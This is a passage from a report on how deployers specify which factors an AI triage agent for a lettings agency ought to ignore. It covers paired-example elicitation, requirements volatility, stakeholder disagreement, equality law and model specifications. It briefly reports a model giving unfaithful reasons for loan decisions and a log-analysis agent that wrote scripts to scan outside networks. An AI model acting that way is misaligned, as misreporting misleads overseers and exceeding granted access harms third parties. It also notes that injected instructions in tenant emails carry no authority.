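At the usual 5% significance threshold, about one factor in 20 would seem to have an effect by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues correct for this by dividing the threshold by the number of factors, which here gives 0.25%. The first four factors in the table meet this stricter threshold but rent does not, so the model asks about those four.

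The model begins with tone. It shows the manager a polite and a rude message about the same dripping tap, without revealing what the agent did, and asks, "Should these get the same grade, or different ones?" The manager says "the same". The model then adds a threat to hit the plumber, and the manager replies, "No, that one comes straight to me." Threats are therefore an exception to the rule that tone should not change the grade. The manager also says that of course an email and an app message should get the same grade, and says the same about old and new property codes.

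It is less clear whether the hour should matter, so the model writes three possible rules and picks messages for which they give different answers. For each message, it asks whether the grade should be the same at 2 p.m. and 2 a.m.

| Message | Rule A: the hour never matters | Rule B: it matters for water and gas | Rule C: it matters if the message is vague | Manager's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
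| "Water in the kitchen, please come" | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| "The kitchen tap drips about once a minute" | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| "Something is wrong with the lights" | Same | Same | Different | Different |

Rules A and B each contradict two of the manager's answers, and rule C fits all of them. The manager has made seven judgements in all and has never had to put a rule into words. The model still has to ask for a tolerance, and should read the finished statements back to the manager.

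PICK can guarantee that its cases separate the rules because it works with formal languages, in which a program can calculate where two rules differ. "Vague" has no formal definition, so a language model would have to write the messages and someone would have to check them. None of these studies tested the whole sequence with a deployer.

### Approval without thought

A manager who trusts the model may agree to whatever it proposes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowd workers shifted their answers towards a language model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous labelling task. The study leaves open whether people who know the subject would be less influenced. Korn and colleagues saw something similar in their interviews, where their chatbot's ideas sometimes steered the conversation. One participant who didn't know how a booking should work asked the chatbot for help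 and got a ready-made scenario.

In one problem from PICK's experiments, participants needed a pattern that recognises valid dates, but none of the four candidates was correct. Only 26% of those who chose from the list noticed, while 66% of those who judged example dates without seeing the list rejected all four. Experience helped little. Of the 13 people in the group that chose from lists who said they regularly used such patterns, none got both this problem and another tricky one right.

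Judging examples has its own drawback. In the study of document policies, people who judged cases were two to four times as likely to reject every candidate, even though one was correct. For irrelevance, this is the better error, because a manager left with no rule knows that the question is still open.

Questions may influence people less than suggestions do. Li, Tamkin and colleagues compared the final judgements of people whom GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found no sign that the questions had shifted people's judgements. But GPT-4 asked for preferences and did not recommend answers. Each group also had only about 20 to 30 people, so the study could have missed a small shift.

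These results suggest that the model should ask for the manager's answer before showing any proposal or the agent's grade. The model can also ask for a reason whenever the manager says "the same". Requiring reasons made crowd workers more careful in Mandel and colleagues' study of hints for children. To detect when a manager has stopped reading, the model can include a pair of messages that obviously deserve different grades, such as one that mentions a smell of gas and the same message without it, and check whether the manager still says "the same".

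### Factors that nobody proposes

An agent is a poor source on what sways it. When Claude Sonnet 4's loan decision flipped with the applicant's religion, it gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications, it justified opposite decisions by calling the same debts too high in one and acceptable in the other. Asking the lettings agent what affects its grades would therefore miss some factors.

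A separate model that proposes factors may also miss some, and Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their system never tests a factor that no one suggests. When they ran it five times on the same loan task, it found an effect of gender every time but an effect of English proficiency only four times. Running the system several times, or using models from different companies to propose factors, should reduce these omissions. The system also accepts suggestions from people, so the manager can add the property codes. The software doesn't need suggestions for anything stored as a field, because it can vary every field in turn. That would catch the phone app but not sarcasm, which isn't stored as a field.

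Averages can also hide rare effects. A sample of 2,000 requests would contain about four of the ten each year in which the hour is the only sign of a burst pipe. Four changed grades would be 0.2% of the sample, far too few to distinguish from chance.

Testing first also misses details that the agent wrongly ignores, and more data won't fix this. If the agent ignores the hour, changing the hour changes no grades, so the model never asks about it. Nothing then prompts the manager to say that "water in the kitchen, please come" is more alarming at 2 a.m. The model should therefore also ask which details ought to raise a grade, and the designer should test whether they do.

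## How quickly do the answers go out of date?

A lettings agency with a busy night phone line could be right to declare the hour of a message irrelevant, because tenants with burst pipes ring instead of writing. If the agency closes the line, those tenants start writing at 2 a.m., and the statement becomes false although nobody has touched it. Requirements engineers use the term "volatility" for the rate at which requirements change after people first state them. Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell (2004), in *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle*, measure it as

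volatility = (requirements added + deleted + modified in a period) ÷ total number of requirements

If an agency has 30 irrelevance statements and adds one, drops one and rewords one in a month, its volatility for that month is 10%.

The single figure combines two kinds of change that slides from the University of Southern California separate. Creep is growth in the number or scope of requirements, while churn is repeated reworking that may leave the number unchanged. For the lettings manager, creep means new factors to rule on and churn means old rulings that no longer hold. NASA suggests also tracking the percentage of the original requirements that remain unchanged, which is closer to what the manager needs to know.

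### Rates from software projects

Nurmuliani and colleagues studied one release of a large business software product that about 120 developers worked on for 16 months in 2002 and 2003. Volatility rose from 6.9% in April 2002 to 16.85% in May, when staff were finishing their reviews of the specification. It then fell to zero by November, apart from a small rise in July. The overall rate was 6%.

The most often quoted figures come from the consultant Capers Jones. Jones (2011), in *Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering*, puts the monthly rate at from under 1% to over 4%, and usually above 2%. Xia (2003), in *Estimating Software Requirements*, summarises an earlier book by Jones that gives 2.0% as the default. Jones's 2011 article describes no sample, and its tables come from his own prediction software. Its example of a large system that grows by 30% over a 36-month project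 works out at less than 1% a month.

Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues (2008), in *Requirements Change*, cite estimates that between 20% and 53% of a project's original requirements change by the end. The lower figure is again from Jones, and the upper one is from a 1995 industry report. So the published rates are old, and several come from Jones.

A constant monthly rate is also a simplification. *Impact of Software Requirement Volatility Pattern on Project Dynamics* (2011) lists projects in which change requests rose steeply, declined, or peaked and then fell. NASA expects them to decline. Its *R015*, which describes volatility as a project risk, sets the acceptable level at 40% at the critical design review and 10% by the review before testing.

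### Thirty statements after a year

If a fraction *r* of the statements fails each month, and every statement is equally likely to fail, the number still valid after a year is

30 × (1 − *r*)¹²

| Monthly rate | Still valid after 12 months |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 28.2 |
| 1% | 26.6 |
| 2% | 23.5 |
| 4% | 18.4 |

At the usual published rate of 2%, 23 or 24 of the manager's 30 statements would still be valid, and an agent that followed all 30 would be wrong about six or seven factors.

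That is probably too pessimistic, because volatility includes added requirements, which don't make old ones false. Nurmuliani and colleagues sorted 37 requests that each asked for one kind of change. Twenty-one added requirements, 8 deleted them and 8 modified them, mostly by rewording for clarity. If the same proportions applied to the agency, only 16 in 37 changes would affect an existing statement. The monthly failure rate would drop from 2% to about 0.9%, leaving 27 valid statements after a year. The other changes would add about four factors that the manager had not yet ruled on.

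All these rates describe software that people are still building. For software in use, Jones estimates growth of 4% to 15% a year, or between one and five additions to a list of 30. He gives no separate figure for old requirements that stop being true. The calculation therefore suggests that the manager should expect a handful of changes a year, but it can't show which statements will fail.

### Changes in the world and late discoveries

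Davis and colleagues distinguish changes in what people need, changes in what they believe they need, and changes in the document. At the agency these could look like this:

| What changed | Example | Was the old statement ever right? |
|---|---|---|
| The need | The agency closes its night phone line, so the hour starts to matter | Yes, until the line closed |
| The manager's view of the need | The manager sees a vague 2 a.m. message graded "routine" and realises that the hour always mattered | No |
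| The document | Someone replaces "politeness" with "tone", which also covers how frightened a tenant sounds | Yes, until the edit |

Better elicitation at the start can prevent the second kind of change but not the first. Davis and colleagues point out that changes in need happen unnoticed and that nobody on the project can slow them down.

Most published rates combine the different kinds of change. One presentation from the University of Southern California covers only requirements that evolve over time and leaves out the repair of defective ones, but Nurmuliani and colleagues counted both. They recorded a reason for each of the 37 requests, so we can roughly separate the two kinds. About 14 followed from new plans or circumstances, such as a change in product strategy or a function that had become obsolete. The other 23 came from people understanding the product better or correcting something,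 such as a missing or unclear requirement. Another reader might classify a few differently, but late discovery seems to account for at least as many requests as real change.

Xia's summary similarly reports that many changes begin only when clients see the new software's screens and output. According to Jones's figures, joint sessions with users and prototypes can reduce the monthly rate of change from 2% to perhaps 0.5%. Neither practice prevents changes in the world, so if the figures are right, up to three quarters of ordinary volatility comes from things people knew, or could have known, at the start. Much of this knowledge is presumably tacit.

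### Criteria that change as people look at outputs

People also revise what they want from an AI system while they are judging its outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs and called this effect "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade, but grading leads them to add criteria and reinterpret existing ones. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs a person had seen, so nobody could have written them down beforehand. A lettings manager who works through 30 pairs of messages may be applying a different standard by the end, and should look at the first few again.

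Two years later, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, described the same pattern across whole projects. They interviewed 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States and concluded that teams discover an agent's requirements in a repeating cycle. They call this cycle Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery (BARD).

1. The team scopes the need with the client and decides which parts of the work call for an agent.
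2. It builds the agent, which mostly means writing and refining the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives.
3. It observes the agent on test cases and awkward cases, often over repeated runs, and the client decides whether the behaviour is good enough.
4. It revises the requirements, because failures expose some that nobody had written down.

After reviewing its agent's failures, one team added a requirement against unfounded confidence, and the product manager delayed the release. Another practitioner said that an agent for analysing computer logs took its role as an "analyst" too literally and began writing scripts to scan outside networks. Presumably nobody had ever wanted either behaviour. A deployer should expect to make most of these late discoveries in the first weeks of use.

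The cycle is common but not universal. One participant, on a small and well-defined project, said that a simple specification written at the start had been "pretty spot on". Cannavale and colleagues did not count changes or examine any prompts, so the study has no rates. They relied on the accounts of 36 practitioners, 26 of them software developers. Deployers may revise their wishes more or less often than the developers' accounts suggest.

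BARD also shows how an irrelevance statement could disappear by accident. Participants said that the system prompt often replaces a separate requirements document, but one called it a requirements decision and another called it a technical tweak. A third said, "I often have to change old prompts because the requirement changes." A developer who thinks of the prompt as a technical matter might shorten it to save money and delete the exception for threats to staff without asking the manager. Cannavale and colleagues recommend reviewing prompts with the people concerned, keeping old versions, and recording which decision each part of a prompt implements.

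Developers often leave changes to their prompts undocumented. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,262 prompt changes in 243 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Most changes added or modified text, usually while developers were building new features, and only 21.9% were documented in the notes that accompany a change. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 files of standing instructions for coding agents and found that developers frequently make small additions to them. Both studies looked at programmers' files, so they show that instructions keep changing but not whether deployers' wishes changed too.

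### Asking the same question twice

People can answer the same question differently at different times without having changed their minds. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. Only the order of presentation varied. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers around 10% to 18% of the time. They were less consistent on cases that they found difficult and that took them longer to decide.

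The lettings manager is likely to be more consistent than this about spelling, which is an easy case, but perhaps no more consistent about a vague message at night. Kidney allocation is a moral dilemma with no routine answer, so the percentages may not apply to everyday work, but the method of repeating the questions does. Suppose the manager answers 30 questions, answers them again a week later and gives four different answers. A year later, the manager changes six of the original answers. Only about two of those changes suggest a lasting shift, because ordinary inconsistency would produce the other four. Without the repeat after a week, the agency might rewrite six rules when only two needed it.

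A factor the manager wavers on also needs different treatment from one on which they have firmly changed their mind. The wavering may mean that the scope is wrong and the manager is thinking of a leak one day and a door handle the next. Asking for an example each time would reveal this.

### What a changed standard costs

After the manager changes an answer, someone has to change the agent. *Elicited Adaptation*, the 2026 paper in which Shah had crowd workers judge pairs of defendants, works out how far a system's scores must move when people's standard changes. The standard has two parts, which Shah elicited separately.

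Ten people first looked at 500 pairs of defendants from each of two populations, African-American and Caucasian, and answered "Should a risk assessment system treat these two defendants similarly?" Shah fitted a measure of similarity to the majority answers to establish which cases belong together. The 60 crowd workers then set the tolerance by answering "Is this score difference acceptable for similarly-situated defendants?" about pairs that counted as similar, with scores from 0 to 1.

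For each person, Shah estimated the gap at which they would accept half the pairs. The median was 0.039 among the 30 Black respondents, who judged African-American defendants, and 0.063 among the 30 White respondents, who judged Caucasian defendants. The evidence for a real difference between the panels is weak. Shah reports no repeat session, so we cannot tell from this study whether the same people would have set the same tolerances a month later.

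The cost calculation starts with two similar cases. If their scores are *h*₁ and *h*₂ and the new standard allows a gap of *c*, the smallest change that brings them into line moves each score by

½ × (|*h*₁ − *h*₂| − *c*)

or by nothing if the gap is already within *c*. Suppose the old standard allowed a gap of 0.4 and the new one allows 0.1. In the worst case the scores are 0 and 0.4, so each has to move by ½ × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.15, to 0.15 and 0.25. If the two scores were already equal, neither has to move. In the other direction, from 0.1 to 0.4, the cost is always zero, because any two scores within 0.1 of each other are also within 0.4.

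Scores have to move further to meet a new standard when cases are linked. Shah gives an example with four cases that score 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, where the old standard allows neighbours to differ by 0.33. A new standard halves the allowed gap between the first two cases and between the last two. Meeting the new standard alone moves each score by about 0.08, but this widens the middle gap to 0.5, which breaks the old standard. Meeting both standards requires moving scores by up to 0.17.

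Suppose nobody yet knows whether the tighter limit will apply to the two outer pairs or to the middle one. To satisfy both versions and the old standard, a designer has to move some scores by 0.25, three times what either new version would need on its own. With more cases this multiple can be larger, up to *n* − 1 for *n* cases. If the lettings manager is still deciding between two rules, waiting for the decision may allow much smaller changes than building an agent that is safe under both.

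Shah also trained prediction models under different tolerances. Tightening the tolerances from 0.10 for both groups to the elicited 0.039 and 0.063 reduced the share of similar pairs with too large a gap from 22.1% to 3.4%. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 68.1% to 67.2%, but these results come from one dataset, and the training data described defendants slightly differently from the cards that people had judged.

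These figures measure only changes in scores and leave out the manager's time, the new tests and any retraining. The figure of zero for loosening a standard should also be read with care when the old statement wrongly called something irrelevant. Suppose the manager withdraws the statement that the hour doesn't matter after the designer has trained the agent on it. The agent meets the looser standard without any change, because that standard allows day and night grades to differ but doesn't require it. But the agent still ignores the hour. To recover the lost clue, the manager has to add a requirement that vague messages get a higher grade at night, and the designer has to train and test the agent for it.

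### A date, a reason and a trigger

Davis and colleagues argue against freezing requirements, though changes are expensive enough that an agency might prefer to freeze its list. They accept reports that projects ran late or over budget whenever requirements changed by more than 0.5% to 1% a month. But they argue that a project that refuses all changes only looks successful, because it finishes on time and delivers something people no longer need. They think requirements should change at the same rate as needs. They offer no new data, but their argument applies well to statements about what is irrelevant, because an agency can easily keep an outdated statement on file, and the harm falls on the tenant whose message the agent misjudges.

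The agency can't observe needs directly, so each statement should include something to show when to review it. A date shows how old the statement is. A reason shows what the statement depends on, and the manager can usually derive a trigger from it, which is an event that should prompt a review.

| Statement | Date | Reason | Review if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hour doesn't matter | 2 March | Tenants with emergencies ring the night line | The line closes, changes its hours or goes unanswered |
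| Old and new property codes are equivalent | 2 March | The old codes only name a former landlord | The agency reuses the codes or changes its software |
| Rent doesn't matter | 9 March | Tenants with the same fault have the same claim on a plumber | The agency sells a new kind of repair contract, or the law changes |
| Politeness doesn't matter, except for threats to staff | 9 March | Tone says nothing about the fault | A tenant or a plumber disputes a grade |

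Having to write down a reason also helps managers notice mistakes early. A manager who has to write "tenants with emergencies ring the night line" may remember that some tenants don't have the number. If the manager can't give a reason, the statement is a guess and should get an early review.

Triggers miss changes that nobody connects with the list, such as a gradual increase in tenants who work nights, so the agency also needs regular reviews. At the pessimistic rate of 2% a month, a review every three months would find one or two failed statements out of 30. An annual review would find six or seven, some of which would have been misleading the agent for most of the year. BARD suggests that early use brings many discoveries, so it makes sense to review the list after the first few weeks and then less often.

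A review can be short. For each statement, the manager sees one or two of the paired examples that settled it, without the earlier answer, and says again whether the two cases deserve the same grade. If the answer differs, the interviewer asks what has changed. A manager who says "We closed the night line" is reporting a change in circumstances, while one who says "I hadn't thought of that" has noticed something the first interview missed. If the manager says "I'm not sure", the interviewer offers another example and tries again a week later.

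Some events call for retesting the agent but not for questioning the manager again. Ge and colleagues note that changes to prompts, models or interfaces can alter behaviour that people had accepted. When the designer replaces the model, the statement about politeness is as true as before, but the evidence that the agent follows it is out of date. Keeping the two checks separate saves the manager from answering the same questions at every software update.

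### Are irrelevance statements more stable?

What should not matter may change more slowly than what should. Businesses constantly want new features, and in Nurmuliani and colleagues' project, improved functions and product strategy prompted 9 of the 21 requests to add requirements. An agency may change its plumbers, prices and response times every year but never want a tenant's spelling to affect how urgently it treats a leak. Statements that rest on a principle, such as treating tenants equally whatever rent they pay, should last as long as the agency holds that principle.

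Other irrelevance statements rest on facts, and these can go out of date more easily than an ordinary requirement. A statement that a factor never matters covers every situation within its scope, including those that did not exist when the manager made it, so one new arrangement can make it false. For example, if the agency launches a phone app and reserves it for routine repairs, "The channel doesn't matter" may no longer be true, although "Send gas leaks to the emergency engineer" is still a good rule. The list as a whole also goes out of date whenever the agency adds a field to its records, because nobody has yet said whether the agent should ignore the new field.

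None of the volatility studies separately counted statements about what to ignore, and neither BARD nor *Elicited Adaptation* followed such statements over time, so the claim that they are more stable is untested. The reasons attached to the statements are a better guide to when to recheck them than any general rate of change. The manager can leave "tenants with the same fault have the same claim" alone for a long time, but should check "tenants with emergencies ring the night line" whenever something about the phones changes.

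## Whose answer counts when people disagree?

So far the lettings manager has answered every question alone. Other people also have views on what the agent should ignore, and some of them can overrule the manager.

The manager and a colleague in the same office may disagree about what the agent should ignore. The manager wants it to ignore how often a tenant has written before, because some tenants complain about everything. The maintenance coordinator, who sends out the plumbers, objects that a third message about the same damp patch usually means the first two repairs failed.

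The people the agent affects may disagree with the deployer too. The manager wants the four-hour repair contract to count. A tenant who can't afford the contract and waits while a neighbour with the same leak gets a plumber may think money should be irrelevant.

A third conflict is between the manager's instructions and the law. The manager considers tenants' health private and tells the agent to ignore it. But a tenant who uses a wheelchair has asked the agency to treat lift faults as urgent, and the agency may be legally required to agree.

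The deployer can also disagree with the designer. Suppose the manager says that everything except the fault is irrelevant, and a tenant reporting a broken boiler also mentions chest pains. The designer may have trained the model to respond to a danger to life regardless of the deployer's instructions.

### How much people differ

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 crowd workers about 1,500 pairs of online comments that mention different social groups. They took the pairs from the earlier study by Dorner and colleagues, choosing those that people had disagreed about most. Each worker judged 20 pairs. For each pair, workers could say that deleting only one of the two comments would be unfair, or accept different treatment by choosing one of three other answers.

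The researchers measured disagreement on each pair as

*u* = 1 − sum over all answers *i* of *p*ᵢ²

where *p*ᵢ is the share of people who gave answer *i*. This is the chance that two answers drawn at random differ. If six people out of ten choose one answer and the others split two, one and one, *u* is 0.58. The median for workers' own opinions was 0.558, so on a typical pair in this contentious set, two people were more likely to disagree than to agree.

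Differences between groups were smaller than this might suggest. The table gives each group's odds of accepting different treatment relative to a comparison group, where 1 means no difference.

| Group | Compared with | Relative odds |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | Bachelor's degree or higher | 0.56 |
| High school diploma | Bachelor's degree or higher | 0.79 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81 |
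| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10 (could be chance) |
| White | Non-White | 0.94 (could be chance) |
| Men | Women | 1.01 (could be chance) |

If graduates accepted different treatment in 30% of their answers, relative odds of 0.79 would mean that people with a high school diploma accepted it in about 25%. The paper's text and table contradict each other on which age group favoured equal treatment more, so the direction of that effect is uncertain. Workers were also less willing to accept different treatment when a pair of comments differed in gender than when it differed in race, with relative odds of 0.68.

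Workers also guessed what the average American would answer. The share of guesses that matched their own opinions ranged from 73% among LGBTQ+ workers to 90% among people over 67. A manager who tries to answer for the tenants may likewise be reporting the manager's own view.

To see whether the differences carry over into AI systems, Lerner and colleagues trained separate programs on each group's answers, this time using the guesses about the average American. Programs trained on different groups performed differently on a common test for gender, race and age, but they were not reliably best at predicting the answers of the group they were trained on. On answers from non-White workers, a program trained on White workers' answers had a balanced accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 55.6% for one trained on non-White workers' answers. All the programs were weak, since guessing gives 50%.

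The researchers then combined the programs' predictions by vote, giving each group equal weight, and compared the result with a single program trained on all the answers. Voting did significantly better for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly worse for none. Combining several programs often improves predictions, so equal weighting may not be the reason. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.5% for non-White workers and from 63.0% to 68.4% for White workers, so the gap between them grew slightly.

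People in the newer study by Nguyen and colleagues also disagreed, for example on whether a model may take a defendant's age into account. None of these studies was done with colleagues from one workplace, who share more knowledge than crowd workers and may disagree less.

### Factors the law removes and factors it adds

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 forbids people who manage rented homes from treating a tenant worse because of race (including nationality), disability, sex, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, or pregnancy and maternity. The part of the Act on rented homes does not cover age, so it allows a manager to give priority to a 90-year-old who has no heating.

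The Act also forbids indirect discrimination, which means applying a rule to everybody that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage without good justification. An agent that grades badly spelled messages lower could disadvantage tenants who write in a second language in this way, and a test that only swaps surnames would not detect it.

The law can require disability to be taken into account. Once a disabled tenant asks, the manager of a rented home must take reasonable steps to change a practice that puts the tenant at a substantial disadvantage. If giving priority to lift faults is a reasonable step, "health is irrelevant" is an unlawful rule for that tenant. The tenant may also make the request in a repair message, and an agent told to ignore health could miss it.

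This changes the form of the irrelevance statement. The Act allows more favourable treatment of disabled people, so a requirement of identical grades would be too strict. A better condition for two messages that differ only in the tenant's disability is

urgency(disability mentioned) ≥ urgency(disability not mentioned)

The agent may then raise a grade because of a disability but never lower it.

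### Deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a deployer as a person, company, public authority or other body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. Here the word also covers someone who buys a household robot. The Act's "provider" is roughly the designer.

Deployers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. They must keep its logs for at least six months, tell people when it makes or helps make certain decisions about them, and suspend it if it poses a serious risk. Where they control the input data, they must also make sure it is relevant to the system's purpose and sufficiently representative. That last duty requires them to judge relevance, but the Act doesn't ask them for a list of factors to ignore.

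These duties do not yet apply, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as deciding on public benefits or ranking emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. Grading repairs for a private agency is probably not on the list. Even if it were, the Act would cover a British agency only if people in the EU used its system's output. The delay doesn't affect discrimination law, which already applies.

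### What designers let deployers set

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions at five levels:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System rules, which only OpenAI can set or change.
3. Developer instructions, from whoever builds an application on the model.
4. User instructions, from the people who use the application.
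5. Guidelines, which give way even to hints in the context.

The lettings agency, or a firm that builds the agent for it, is the developer. OpenAI replaced this text on 29 October 2026 with a version organised around five values. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

Under this ranking, the manager's instruction to ignore politeness outranks a tenant's wish to the contrary. It also outranks the model's guesses. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. In the 2025 text, quoted material and the output of other software carry no authority. If the agent receives tenants' emails in that form, it should treat the sentence "grade this as an emergency" as information,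 not as an order.

OpenAI itself decides some of what its models should ignore. Its updated Model Spec tells the model not to use context "merely because it is available". The model should also approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it should not infer that request from what it thinks people want to hear. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that only explicit instructions can override such defaults, so that any change stays visible. This is a reason for the manager to write exceptions down instead of expecting the agent to infer them.

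Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that deployers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz reports that the description of root rules now puts more emphasis on breaking the law and exposing private information. An instruction to put tenants of one nationality last should therefore fail.

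OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to use judgement where their instructions don't cover a case. But the passages Mowshowitz quotes warn a model against replacing a person's decision, including a developer's, with its own idea of what that person really wants. So if the manager gives a lawful but unwise instruction, such as saying that the hour is irrelevant, the model may point out the vague 2 a.m. message but should normally obey. The warning helps only if the agency gives the agent somewhere to send it and someone reads it.

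Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls the deployer an "operator" and compares it to a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow an unexplained instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, but should give the operator less benefit of the doubt the more harm the instruction could do. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against them. Whatever an operator says, Claude should refuse to take part in illegal discrimination against users and should point them to emergency services when life is at risk. So the agent should respond to the tenant with chest pains if the tenant is chatting with it. If the agent only reads forwarded emails, the tenant may not count as a user. Claude should still consider the tenant's wellbeing, but it is less clear that these guarantees apply.

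Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so the agency should include some of these limits in its own tests.

### Writing down who decides

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, argue that decisions about an agent's authority are requirements, though teams often hide them in prompts and software settings. They propose a written policy that sorts actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. In their hospital discharge example, agents may read a patient's chart and draft instructions for a clinician to approve, but may never sign the discharge orders.

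The policy also states when the agent must stop, which sources it should trust, and when it must ask a person. In the hospital, a conflict that remains after a set number of attempts goes to a clinician, and if a time limit passes, the on-call clinician takes over.

At the lettings agency, the agent could grade a case on its own when nobody disputes any statement that affects the case. When a disputed factor would change the grade, it could propose a grade and wait for approval. It could never edit the list of irrelevance statements or lower a grade because of nationality, no matter who asked.

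Arora and colleagues developed the policy with advice from two experienced practitioners and have not tested it on a working system. The tiers limit the agent but don't settle whose view should prevail. Arora and colleagues leave for future research what oversight role each person should have and what someone can do after the agent makes a mistake. The agency could name an owner for each irrelevance statement, for example the coordinator for statements about repairs and the manager for those about fairness, and record who may overrule that owner.

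### Votes, vetoes, separate rules and escalation

Some disagreements need evidence more than a procedure. The agency can check its records to see how often a third message about the same fault followed a failed repair. If it often did, the manager will probably give way. But the records can't settle whether a paid contract should buy a faster repair.

Majority vote is quick, and Dorner and colleagues used it for their comment pairs, but it loses knowledge that only a few people have. Suppose five staff members review each irrelevance statement, and each independently has a 30% chance of spotting a real exception and a 10% chance of objecting to a sound statement.

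| Rule for rejecting a statement | False statements caught | Sound statements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of the five object | 16% | 1% |
| Anyone objects | 83% | 41% |

A veto catches far more statements that wrongly call a factor irrelevant, and accepting those is usually the worse error. But it would reject about 12 of 30 sound statements, perhaps including those on spelling and politeness, and leave the agent free to react to both. The agency also has to decide whether a single objection keeps a factor in use or rules it out. An objection should keep a possible sign of danger, such as the hour, in use and rule out a possible ground of unfair treatment, such as a surname.

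Neither rule helps people who have no vote. If only staff take part, the tenant without a contract has no say, and if all the tenants vote, those who need unusual help may still lose. The agency should at least keep the individual answers. Lerner and colleagues found that programs trained only on majority verdicts predicted people's judgements less accurately than programs trained on every answer.

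Separate standards let each group keep its own rule. One branch of the agency could count repeat messages and another could ignore them, with each statement specifying the branch it covers. But two tenants with the same leak may then get different grades because of where they live. Dividing the standards by a protected characteristic would be worse. A system that applied the separate tolerances of Shah's two panels would hold African-American and Caucasian defendants to different standards of consistency.

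Escalation sends the disagreement to a named person, which takes time. The agency can reduce the number of escalations by having its software grade each affected request with and without the disputed factor, and escalating only when the grades differ. If 400 requests a year are repeat messages and the history changes the grade in 15% of them, the manager has 60 cases to decide, or just over one a week. The agency can also use those decisions to find where the rule needs an exception. Someone other than the person who wrote the disputed rule should still make them, at least when a tenant complains. Until someone decides, the higher of the two grades should apply, because nobody may be available at 2 a.m.
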